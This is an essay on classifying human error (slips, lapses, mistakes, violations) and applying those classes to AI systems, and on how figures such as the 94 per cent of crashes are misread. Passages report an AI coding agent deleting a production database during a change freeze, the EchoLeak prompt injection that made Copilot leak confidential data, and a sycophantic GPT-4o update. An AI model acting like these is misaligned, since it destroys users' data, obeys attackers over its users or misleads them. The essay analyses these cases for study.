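# Which Human Errors AI Systems Remove and Which They Inherit

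## How is human error classified, and can the classes be applied to a machine?

In safety research, a human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended, what a rule required or what the task needed. Psychologists and engineers have sorted such errors into classes for about half a century, mostly to explain accidents in aviation, nuclear power, railways and medicine and to choose remedies. The classes have a new use now that AI systems drive cars, read scans, write software and work as agents (programs that choose and carry out a series of actions with little supervision). They can help predict which of a person's errors will stop when such a system replaces that person, because this depends on the kind of error.

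A driver who runs a red light may have pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. She may have driven this road for years and forgotten that the council put up a signal last week. She may have seen the amber and wrongly judged that she had time to cross. Or she may have seen the red and gone through anyway because she was late. A roadside camera would take the same picture each time. A reminder on the dashboard might help the driver who forgot, and a longer amber might help the one who misjudged, but neither would do much for the driver in a hurry.

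### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by intention. If the person did not intend to act, he calls the event an involuntary action, not an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan was inadequate and the error is a mistake.

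A slip is an action that departs from a sound plan because attention or execution fails, like the foot on the wrong pedal. A lapse is a step or intention in a sound plan that the person forgets, like the forgotten signal. A mistake is an action that follows the plan when the plan itself is wrong, as with the misjudged amber. A violation is a deliberate departure from a known rule, whether or not the person means harm, as with the late driver.

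Slips are largely a by-product of skill. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", in which a familiar routine takes over from the intended one. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The top deck struck a low railway bridge and six people died. The driver told the inquest that he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker.

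Mistakes divide further, according to three levels of behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control, as in steering a car. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored procedure applies, so the person has to set an explicit goal, form a plan, and test it in thought or by trial and error. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes at the other two. A physician who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake, in Reason's example, while a junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjustment makes a knowledge-based one. Operators in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident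 faced a situation for which nobody had written a procedure, and Rasmussen quotes some who told Congress that they had been trying to work out which procedure to follow.

The class of an error also affects how likely people are to notice it. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes a study in which Carl Martin Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. About 60 per cent were execution errors, such as calculation mistakes, but the students noticed 83 per cent of these as they worked, so execution errors made up only 29 per cent of those left at the end. Skipped steps were only 9 per cent of the errors made, but the students noticed none of them, so they also made up 29 per cent of those left. A machine that calculated perfectly would therefore have prevented well over half of the errors the students made, but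 less than a third of the ones they failed to notice.

### Behind the operator

The classes so far describe active failures, which are errors by the person at the controls. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) distinguishes these from latent conditions, which are flaws in design, training or organisation that lie dormant until an operator or system meets them. Latent conditions arise from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and those decisions may have been sound at the time. Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident occurs when the holes in several slices line up. In a railway case similar to the red-light one, British studies found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the occasions on which trains passed a signal at danger. This suggests that poor signal visibility was more to blame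 than driver carelessness.

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) turns Reason's model into HFACS, a working scheme for accident investigators. Shappell and Wiegmann built the first version from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions such as mental fatigue, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Unsafe acts are either errors (skill-based, decision or perceptual) or violations (routine or exceptional).

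The borders between classes are partly convention. A train driver used to a green light at a certain point sometimes sees a red one as green. Reason files this among slips and lapses, as a failure of recognition, whereas HFACS has a separate class for perceptual errors. Some specialists question the whole vocabulary. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes a move away from an "old view" of the subject and warns that the simplicity of the phrase "human error" can have unintended consequences for safety and justice. One practical way to heed that warning is to treat each error as a contributing factor, meaning one of possibly several errors or conditions that helped produce a harmful event.

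### Outward form and mechanism

The four red-light drivers did the same thing for different reasons. Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human reliability, classified errors by "phenotype", the visible way in which behaviour departs from a plan, while Reason classified them by "genotype", the underlying cognitive cause. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) compares the two classifications. Hollnagel's nine basic phenotypes include omitting an action, repeating it, starting it too early or too late, and inserting an unplanned action. Combinations of these give more complex forms, such as a reversal (two neighbouring steps in the wrong order) or a capture (part of another routine in the wrong place).

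An observer can record the outward form of an error without knowing what the person was thinking, but needs evidence about the process to name the mechanism. Panko points out that an auditor who has only the finished spreadsheet can see that a formula is wrong, but has little basis for deciding whether its author misunderstood the accounting or pointed at the wrong cell.

Bolton proposes writing down how a trained person would correctly do the task, then classifying each error by where the person's behaviour departs from that procedure and what information they failed to attend to. Bolton had human operators in mind, but finding where behaviour departs from the procedure works just as well for anything that performs a task with a known correct procedure.

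### Can a machine make a slip?

A self-driving car that runs a red light looks the same on a traffic camera as a car driven by a person. Whether the car made a slip is harder to say, because Reason first asks whether there was an intention behind the action. If software has no intentions, everything it does is involuntary action in his scheme, like a reflex, and none of it is error. The category of violations is even harder to apply, because Shappell and Wiegmann define them as wilful disregard of the rules, and it is unclear in what sense a program could have a will.

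An investigator can apply the classes to a machine functionally, by using the system's stated plan, its instructions, and the information it had in place of an intention. Suppose an agent's log contains all three, along with every action. If the plan would have worked but one action departs from it, that action is a slip. If the agent later omits a planned step or fails to act on an earlier instruction, that is a lapse. If the actions match the plan but the plan was wrong given the available information, the agent made a mistake. Breaking a rule is a violation only if the rule appears in the instructions and the log shows that the agent planned to depart from it. The category of latent conditions applies unchanged, because its definition doesn't refer to the operator's mind.

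Older theory gives this approach some support. Panko quotes the psychologists John Senders and Neville Moray, who define an action as an error if the actor did not intend it, if it was not what a set of rules called for or an outside observer wanted, or if it took the system outside its accepted limits. Only the first test involves an intention. Rasmussen distinguished the causes of physical events from the reasons for a function. He argued that because people design technical systems for definite purposes, explaining a machine by its purpose is as important as explaining it by physical causes. On that view, we can properly say that a braking system failed to do what it was designed to do.

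The objection is that the functional answer assumes the machine has a mind while claiming to rely only on its log. "Plan", "forget" and "deliberate" are words for people, and a line of text that begins with the word "plan" need not determine what the program does next. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a poker experiment of 150 hands in which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the odds on offer and the decision rule before it acted. In 218 of its wrong decisions, the model had written down the inputs and the rule but acted against them. In all but about one of these errors, the model should have raised under the rule but called, checked or folded instead. Its stated chance of winning exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so these were not close decisions.

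By the functional test, those 218 decisions are slips, because the stated plan was sound and the action departed from it. But the actions departed in the same direction nearly every time, which also looks like the model following a second plan, roughly "play safe", that it never wrote in the box for rules. Reason would add that human slips are far from random as well. The label "slip" correctly describes a mismatch between the record and the action, but the log is not enough to establish what caused it.

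The functional answer still holds despite that concession, because investigators of human error also infer intentions from words and behaviour. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) applied the same definitions of error to people and models. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing unfamiliar puzzle games, and collected the published reasoning records of language-model agents on the same games. The definitions distinguished false beliefs about a game's rules, attempts that failed to reach their stated goal, and execution errors, in which an input deviated from the intended operation. The spoken commentary is incomplete, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect its actual reasoning, so neither gives direct access to an intention.

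Different analysts may also classify the same error differently. Panko considers a taxonomy a failure if people cannot apply it consistently. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this on failed runs by AI agents in retail service, cloud maintenance and web tasks. Two of their nine categories closely match the distinction between execution and planning errors: the agent either deviates from a correct plan or forms a wrong one. Annotators choose between them by asking whether the plan was correct. Three annotators independently labelled 30 runs and agreed closely, with an average kappa (a measure of agreement that discounts chance) of 0.89. So people seem able to distinguish slips from mistakes consistently in machines, at least where the machine leaves a readable record. The categories do not support finer distinctions, because the one for deviating from a plan also includes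 ignored instructions and policy breaches, which in a person might be slips, lapses or violations.

Of the classes of human error, violations transfer least well to machines. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had done so without permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 695 incidents. The deletion looks like a violation because it broke an explicit prohibition. But the agent's later confession doesn't establish the cause, since a language model can produce a fluent confession whatever led to the deletion. Without the log from before the event, we can't tell whether the freeze had dropped out of the agent's working text, which would be a lapse, or was still there and the agent overrode it. Even in a clear case, classing a machine's action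 as a violation establishes only a documented departure from a rule and doesn't assign blame, as it would for a person.

Some machines, such as a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, produce no readable plan that an investigator could compare with their actions. The only written plan is the designers' specification, so it is hard to distinguish bad execution from bad planning.

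### Two attempts at the transfer

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies the causes of human error to AI agents, rather than its classes. It takes the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error well known in aircraft maintenance, and proposes a counterpart in AI agents for each. Fatigue corresponds to an overloaded context, in which the agent needs more text to make its decision than it can process and loses track of earlier instructions, including safety instructions. Stress corresponds to an environment that changes faster than the model can respond. Distraction corresponds to input that draws the model's attention away from its policies, and pressure to a preference for speed over accuracy.

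The paper is a five-page contribution to a conference track for speculative ideas, and its mapping is conceptual, not based on measurements. Some of the pairs are loose. The table of counterparts equates a lack of assertiveness with output that is not relevant enough for whoever uses it next, while the discussion equates it with an agent that loses track of an instruction among many others, which is a different fault. The fatigue pair is better but also shows the limits of the method. A tired nurse and an overloaded agent may both omit a safety step. But the nurse's condition depends on hours awake and improves with sleep, whereas the agent's depends on how much text it has to handle and may clear when somebody opens a new session, so scheduling breaks would not help it.

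Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, are more guarded. Their framework, which draws on methods such as HFACS, traces an incident to three kinds of factor. System factors come from development, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions to the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook part of the existing code (observation), misunderstand what a subscription is (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution).

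Ezell and colleagues call cognitive errors "an analytic category", which they use to generate hypotheses about what went wrong without implying a human-like mental state. They also warn that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful to the process behind its answer. They apply this caution to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make it reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have identified the attacker's commands as malicious and followed them anyway. In a human clerk, the first would be a mistake and the second probably a violation. Ezell and colleagues leave open which happened, because the public record lacks the activity logs and reasoning traces that could settle it.

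Other researchers have dropped the human classes and built their own from machine failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) merges more than sixty named categories from 27 papers into six clusters, which follow the stages from an agent's reasoning to its actions. Wang and colleagues derived twelve failure modes from their incidents, with attention to what the user could know, stop or undo. These schemes avoid the objection that they assume a machine has a mind, and they may well serve engineers better. However, they don't cover the errors of the person who used to do the job, so they cannot show which of those errors have gone. Incident databases don't solve this problem. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository has a field for intentionality, but the AI Incident Database hosts several competing schemes and nobody has applied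 any one of them to all of its records.

### What can happen to an error

When a machine takes over a task, each type of human error can disappear, persist or move, and failures can appear that the person would not have caused. The table lists the five outcomes, with invented examples from the junction.

| Outcome | Definition | At the red light |
|---|---|---|
| Removed error | A human error that no longer occurs once the machine does the task | The car is never late for an appointment, so it does not jump the light to save time |
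| Inherited error | An error the machine repeats under similar conditions, with a traceable source in human data, design or goals | The car speeds up at a late amber because its developers trained it on recordings of drivers who did |
| Transformed error | A failure that looks like the human one from outside but arises by a different mechanism | A driver sees red as green out of habit; the software does so because low sun has washed out the camera image |
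| Relocated error | A human error that a designer, data labeller, maintainer or supervisor now makes instead of the operator | A technician enters the wrong position for the stop line in the car's map |
| New error | A machine failure that a competent person would rarely make | The car brakes hard for a traffic light that is lying on the back of a delivery lorry |

These labels apply to a type of error under given conditions, and one system will usually show several of them. Inherited and relocated errors are easy to confuse when people label the training data. If a labeller clicks the wrong box and a self-driving car later misreads that one signal, the labeller's slip has relocated. If labellers regularly misjudge distances in fog and the car learns to do the same, it has inherited an error of judgement. The remedies also differ, because a second labeller might catch the wrong click but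 would probably misjudge distances in fog too.

Transformed errors cause the most confusion because they look inherited from the outside. Three signs help distinguish them from inherited errors, and each is stronger evidence of inheritance than the one before.

The weakest evidence of a shared error is the same outward form. Hollnagel's list has only nine basic forms, so any two fallible systems will have some in common. The poker model's timid play resembles that of a cautious beginner, but the resemblance alone does not show that the errors have the same cause.

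A shared error means more if the same conditions trigger it in people and in the machine. Reason recalls a children's game in which the answers to a series of questions are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and the last question asks what the white of an egg is called. Most people answer "yolk". If a model answered "yolk" only after the rhymes, it would share the human trigger as well as the human answer. An overloaded agent does not pass this test for inherited fatigue, because long hours have no effect on it. Reviewers can collect this evidence routinely if they record triggers separately from mechanisms, as *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes for hospital reviews of AI failures. In its example, the trigger is a possible drug interaction, and the mechanism is a gap between detecting a problem and acting on it.

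The same condition can trigger an error in both a person and a machine even if the machine did not copy the error from people. Reason's general rule is that when a mental process lacks some of the information it needs, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. A program that learns statistical patterns from text could acquire the same tendency because frequent answers are usually right.

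The strongest sign that a machine has inherited an error is therefore a traceable human source, meaning particular data, labels, feedback, design choices or goals that contain or reward the error. The best test is to change the source and see whether the machine's error changes with it. Flattery in chatbots is a promising candidate for an inherited error, because users sometimes rate answers that agree with them above correct ones, and developers train models on those ratings. Tracing a specific failure is harder. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively agreeable. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including one meant to make better use of user feedback. This explanation remained a hypothesis even though OpenAI had full access to the model and its training records.

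## Does a high share of human error mean that automation could prevent most harm?

*You Can't Count Errors*, a chapter of a field guide to human error, cites Richard Cook, who calls it a myth that a 70 per cent share of human error represents the distance left to full safety. Arguments for automation often start from such totals. The most quoted figures are that human error causes 94 per cent of car crashes and 80 per cent of shipping accidents, and that medical errors kill as many as 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. These figures make it seem that a machine that never looks away or loses patience could prevent nearly all of this harm.

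The relevant quantity for automation is the avoidable share, which is the fraction of present harm that would not occur if the machine did the task, minus any harm the change itself causes. None of the three figures measures this.

### The 94 per cent of road crashes

The road figure comes from a survey that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran from 2005 to 2007. Its researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the scene was cleared. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and collected data on at least 600 items. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes how they then reduced each crash to what the vehicle was doing, the critical event that made the crash unavoidable, and the critical reason for that event. They normally chose one critical reason per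 crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment. They listed anything else that might have contributed as an associated factor.

This method tends to produce a high human share because the critical reason is "often the last failure in the causal chain". A driver controls the car until impact, so the last failure is usually the driver's.

In one of NHTSA's own worked examples, a woman was overtaking a minivan in heavy rain when her pickup truck spun into a concrete wall. The rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, and she had felt the back of the truck slip. NHTSA uses the case to illustrate vehicle deficiency, but the researchers recorded the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions", and listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors. The crash therefore counts towards the 94 per cent. A self-driving system might have chosen a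 lower speed, but only if it could tell how little grip the tyres had.

*Critical Reasons for Crashes* (NHTSA, 2018) is a short summary covering 5,470 crashes, which represent about 2.2 million nationwide. The researchers assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 per cent of them (the famous number), to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent, and could not determine it in the rest. The agency warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. The vehicle's share is low partly because nobody inspected the vehicles in detail, so the researchers mostly inferred vehicle faults from what they could see from outside.

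People often repeat the number without the warning, a habit that Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticises. In Maine, a resident attached the NHTSA summary to written testimony for the state legislature, misquoted the driver's share as 96 per cent, and argued for abolishing vehicle inspections because vehicle condition accounted for only 2 per cent. Inspections exist to catch faults like the pickup's bald tyres. The testimony also applied the 2 per cent to the state's road deaths, but the survey covered crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that brought out an ambulance and left at least one light vehicle needing a tow, and only 0.8 per cent of the drivers involved died.

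The 94 per cent also combines types of error that a machine would affect in very different ways. The table shows the 2008 report's breakdown by type, with the closest class of error for each. The percentages are shares of the crashes assigned to drivers, not of all crashes.

| Type of driver reason | Share | Most common reasons | Closest class of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Failing to look, or looking without seeing (20%); distraction inside the vehicle (11%) | Mostly slips |
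| Decision | 34% | Too fast for conditions (8%); too fast for a curve (5%); false assumption about another road user (5%) | Mistakes and violations |
| Performance | 10% | Overcorrecting (5%); poor steering control (5%) | Slips |
| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep (3%); heart attack or other physical impairment (2%) | None, since the driver intended no action |
| Other or unknown | 8% | | |

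Automation seems most likely to remove recognition errors, because a car with working sensors on all sides does not get distracted. It is harder to predict whether automation would remove decision errors. Someone has to programme the car's speed in the rain or train a model to choose it, and the programmer or the model could get it wrong. Decision errors also include illegal manoeuvres (4 per cent) and aggressive driving (2 per cent), which a developer could design the car to avoid but might not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later recoded the same crashes to estimate which of them self-driving cars might prevent.

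Automation could also prevent some crashes outside the 94 per cent attributed to drivers. In another of NHTSA's examples, a driver went straight through a junction because leaves and branches had completely covered the stop sign. The researchers attributed that crash to the road. A self-driving car with the sign stored in its map might have stopped and avoided the crash.

### The 80 per cent of shipping accidents

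The claim that human error accounts for 80 per cent of maritime accidents does not come from a single survey. Wróbel (2021), in *Searching for the origins of the myth*, traced it back through the literature and found weak support for it. Recent European data give almost the same percentage, but that figure depends on an unusually broad definition of human error.

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) compiles its figures from national investigations. These trace each casualty, such as a collision or a fire, to one or more accident events, and each accident event to one or more contributing factors. According to EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2024* (2024), human action made up 58.4 per cent of the accident events from 2014 to 2023, and "human behaviour" made up 49.8 per cent of the contributing factors. A summary by a marine surveyors' institute, IIMS's *EMSA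 Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2024*, gives a figure of 80.1 per cent, which comes from counting both together.

The following year's edition, EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025), explains how EMSA calculates the combined figure and gives 78.8 per cent for 2015 to 2024. A contributing factor counts as human if it is a form of human behaviour, or if it contributed to an event that was a human action. If fog leads an officer to misjudge the distance to another ship, the misjudgement is a human action, so the fog counts as "influenced by human element". Of all the contributing factors, 64.5 per cent contributed to human actions, and 27 per cent of those were in the category "environment", which includes weather, workplace conditions and the business climate. About 17 per cent of all contributing factors are therefore environmental ones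 that the combined figure counts as human.

"Human behaviour" is a broad category that includes how the crew work together and maintain the ship, as well as two factors on shore, design and system acquisition. If a shipyard designs a confusing control panel, or an owner buys unsuitable equipment, that counts as human behaviour even if nobody on board did anything wrong. Replacing the crew with software would not remove these latent conditions, and would give designers and buyers more decisions in which they could make mistakes.

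The 2025 edition is also inconsistent about what the 78.8 per cent measures. Its executive summary presents the figure as a share of the casualties that authorities investigated, while its detailed section presents it as a share of contributing factors. The arithmetic supports the detailed section. Factors behind human actions make up 64.5 per cent of all factors, and human behaviour behind equipment failures makes up about 12 per cent. Together they account for roughly 76 per cent, and other kinds of event plausibly supply the rest of the 78.8 per cent. A factor count gives extra weight to accidents with long lists of factors, and EMSA notes that human behaviour leads "in number and not necessarily in contribution".

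The investigated accidents are not typical either. According to EMSA, authorities investigated 84.6 per cent of very serious casualties between 2014 and 2023, but less than 1 per cent of the less serious ones. The human error figure is therefore a poor guide to the minor accidents and near misses that make up most of a ship's troubles, and an operator could not use these data to estimate what automation would prevent on an ordinary voyage.

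### Preventable deaths in hospitals

The medical figure is a number of deaths rather than a percentage, but it depends on the same kind of judgement. In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine estimated that between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients died each year from preventable medical errors. It relied on two large chart reviews, one in New York and one in Colorado and Utah. In a chart review, trained screeners search patients' records for signs of trouble, such as an unexpected death or a second operation. Physicians then read the flagged records and judge whether medical care, rather than the disease, caused an injury. If so, they record an adverse event. Deciding whether better care would have prevented it takes a further judgement.

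The upper figure follows from a short multiplication. American hospitals had about 33.6 million admissions in 1997. In the New York study, 3.7 per cent of admissions involved an adverse event, 13.6 per cent of adverse events led to death, and 58 per cent of adverse events were preventable in the reviewers' judgement:

33,600,000 × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

The last number is the weakest. It is a rate for adverse events in general, applied here to fatal ones. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) checked the estimate against the studies behind it. It confirmed the rates of adverse events, 2.9 to 3.7 per cent of admissions, but could not confirm the Institute's number of deaths. The original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event, and nobody had formally assessed whether reviewers judged preventability reliably.

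Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested those judgements in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, published in JAMA in 2001. Fourteen trained internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US veterans, and many of the deaths had several reviewers. They rated 22.7 per cent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable by optimal care, and 6.0 per cent as probably or definitely preventable. These rates were similar to those in earlier studies. Hayward and Hofer then considered how likely the patients were to have survived, and for how long. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, they estimated that about 0.5 per cent of the patients who died, or roughly one patient in every 10,000 admissions, would have lived for three months or more in good cognitive health if their care had been optimal.

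The estimate fell from 22.7 to 0.5 per cent for the same patients and the same care. Part of the fall comes from the stricter question. Many people who die in hospital are already very ill, and a doctor can make an error in treating someone who would have died within weeks anyway. The rest comes from disagreement between reviewers. With two reviewers, the reliability of the ratings was only 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If one physician thinks a patient had a good chance of survival and three others think there was almost none, a study that uses a single reviewer will sometimes record a preventable death that most physicians would reject, and such cases add up across thousands of charts.

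The 0.5 per cent figure comes from a small sample in one hospital system. It relies on physicians' estimates of what would have happened, not on the outcomes of patients who received better care. It also leaves out harm that most people would count. An error that deprives a dying patient of six weeks with her family is still serious, and Hayward and Hofer did not suggest otherwise.

In 2000, Clement McDonald, Michael Weiner and Siu Hui argued in JAMA that the Institute's figures were exaggerated, because the chart reviews had no comparison group to show how many equally sick patients would have died without an adverse event. Lucian Leape, who had helped to run the New York study, disagreed in the same journal. He argued that the reviewers had already been asked to separate the effects of treatment from those of disease, and that the true toll could well be higher, since records omit many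 errors and the studies left out most care outside hospitals. Leape's point about missing errors is a good one, but a fuller count of errors would not show how many deaths would have been avoided without them, which was the question McDonald and his colleagues had raised.

Later estimates are further apart. Martin Makary and Michael Daniel's *Medical Error* (2016) averaged the rates from several studies and extrapolated the result to all US admissions, which gave about 251,000 deaths a year. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020), by Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues, pooled eight studies that had reviewed deaths in hospital. It estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths a year, about 7,000 of them among patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months. The lower numbers deserve more trust as estimates of avoidable death, because the underlying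 studies reviewed deaths specifically and the 7,000 figure accounts for prognosis.

Even if the figure is 7,000, AI could not save all of those lives, because "preventable" in these studies means preventable by optimal care throughout a patient's stay. A program that reads scans might catch a missed tumour, but it would not prevent a surgical infection or a fall from bed.

### Why the presence of an error does not make harm avoidable

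People misread all three figures in the same way. Each figure counts cases in which somebody found an error, or something close to one, but people treat it as the number of cases that would not have happened without the error. Working out that number requires knowing what would have happened if the error had not occurred and everything else had stayed the same.

Suppose that in each of 100 collisions, a driver glanced at her phone and hit a broken-down car that had no lights on. In 60 of them, the car stood just beyond a blind bend, where even an attentive driver would have hit it. Human error is present in all 100 collisions, but removing it would prevent only 40. Better lights might prevent many of those 40 and some of the other 60. Most accidents need several conditions at once, so the shares that different remedies could prevent overlap and can add up to far more than 100 per cent. Even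 if removing driver error would prevent a large share of accidents, better tyres, roads or lighting might too.

An error can also be present without contributing to the crash. In the NHTSA survey, about 12 per cent of drivers were talking to a passenger or on the phone before the crash. The survey covers only crashes, so it can't show whether talking made them more likely. That would require knowing how many drivers talked at similar times and places and arrived safely. In the pickup case, the researchers listed the minivan driver's conversation with her passenger as an associated factor, although she was driving in her own lane when the truck bounced off the wall and hit her.

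Hindsight also makes errors easier to find. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested its effect on medical reviewers in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The proportion of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

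Crash investigators face the same difficulty because they already know that a crash has happened. Some of the survey's categories almost require hindsight. "Inadequate surveillance" includes drivers who looked but did not see, and often the main sign that a driver looked inadequately is that she hit something. Part of the evidence that the pickup was going too fast for the conditions is that it spun. Another driver with better tyres might have passed the minivan at the same speed a minute earlier, and no one would have recorded an error.

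Among these faults, hindsight and single-reason coding make the human share look larger than the avoidable share, but the count also leaves out some avoidable harm because of hidden stop signs and errors missing from medical records. So we shouldn't conclude either that automation can prevent 94 per cent or that it can prevent little. For the pickup truck, the useful question is whether a particular self-driving system would have stayed in its lane on the same bald tyres and in the same rain. The survey's single code for the driver isn't enough to answer this, but the details that the researchers recorded about the tyres, the road and the speed are a place to start.

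## Which errors disappear when no tired, distracted or inconsistent person does the task?

Some errors occur only because the operator has a human body. A drunk driver reacts late because alcohol slows the nervous system, which driving software doesn't have. Others occur because people differ, so the outcome of a case depends on who handles it. A machine can remove both kinds without being especially capable, as long as it lacks their causes.

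### Errors that need a body

Alcohol and other drugs slow reactions and weaken judgement, so an intoxicated driver makes mistakes as well as slips. Sleepiness builds up with hours awake and follows a daily rhythm, but software does not need sleep. A heart attack or a seizure can take away a driver's control within seconds. A machine cannot have either, but its computer can fail just as suddenly, which would be a transformed error. In the Insurance Institute's recoding of the American crash survey, about 10 per cent of crashes involved an incapacitated driver.

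A driver has one pair of eyes and limited attention, so a phone or a passenger can distract them from driving. A self-driving car's cameras cover all directions at once, and a phone or a passenger doesn't divert them from the road. Language models are only partly free of distraction, because irrelevant or overlong text can make them miss an instruction.

People get bored on long watches, and their attention drifts when nothing happens. An officer on a ship's bridge at night, for example, may wait hours for an important light to appear. A detection program runs the same calculation on every camera frame, no matter how long it has been running. The owner loses part of this benefit by asking a person to supervise the program, because watching a machine that rarely fails is also boring.

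Software can't get drunk, and no trial is needed to show this. How many crashes that prevents is a separate question, because software may still hit an unlit car beyond a blind bend.

### Decline over a shift

Researchers can use colonoscopy to measure how doctors' performance changes over a working day. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

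*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed two randomised trials from a hospital in Wuhan, with 1,780 colonoscopies, and compared procedures that ended early in a morning or afternoon session with those that ended late. Without AI, the detection rate fell from 13.7 per cent early in the session to 5.7 per cent late. With AI, it barely changed, from 23.0 to 22.1 per cent.

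The AI group combined two tools, one that marks suspected polyps on the screen and one that monitors how the doctor withdraws the camera, including the speed. With only the marking tool, detection still fell from 25.3 to 14.7 per cent. That drop could be due to chance (P = 0.08, from 268 patients), but it is plausible because a program can mark only what the camera passes over, and a doctor who hurries at the end of a session leaves more of the bowel unseen. With only the withdrawal monitor, the rate held steady at about 20 per cent.

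More recent studies don't repeat the pattern. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) had four Danish centres alternate between two weeks with AI and two weeks without. Among 795 patients, AI raised the detection rate from 46.6 to 59.1 per cent, but neither group showed a significant difference between procedures before and after noon, so there was no evident afternoon decline for AI to prevent.

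In Montreal, adenoma detection declined over the doctor's day only when AI assisted. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, compared 880 assisted procedures with 820 unassisted ones. The assisted detection rate fell from 49.9 per cent in the first three procedures of the day to 39.9 per cent in later ones, while the unassisted rate stayed level, at 39.4 and 40.9 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors grew tired of the alerts. The result comes from a short conference abstract. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the procedures could also explain the decline.

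All three studies test software that assists a doctor, who held the instrument and had to respond to a mark on the screen for it to help. If alert fatigue explains the Montreal result, then assistance creates an error that full replacement would remove. Researchers could test replacing only the doctor's eye by running the software on complete recordings from different hours. The software's reading of any one recording would not depend on the time of day, but recordings from late in the day might still show less of the bowel.

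### Bar codes at the bedside

Bar-code checks are meant to catch a nurse who picks up the wrong drug or goes to the wrong patient. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the computer warns her if they don't match the order. A tired person can misread a label as the name she expects to see, an error the scanner doesn't make.

*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that barcode scanning may reduce errors of drug, dose, patient and route. Scanning has little effect on doses given at the wrong time, which is unsurprising because it doesn't give an overworked nurse more time. Results vary considerably between studies. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* cites one of the larger effects, a reduction in administration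 errors of up to 54 per cent.

The scanner assists the nurse, who still gives the drug, but it can replace the colleague who used to check her work. *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology* reports that pharmacists at a children's hospital said scanning saved time by replacing a colleague's manual double-check. The reviews measured the whole ward process, so their results don't show how the scanner compares with a colleague's check.

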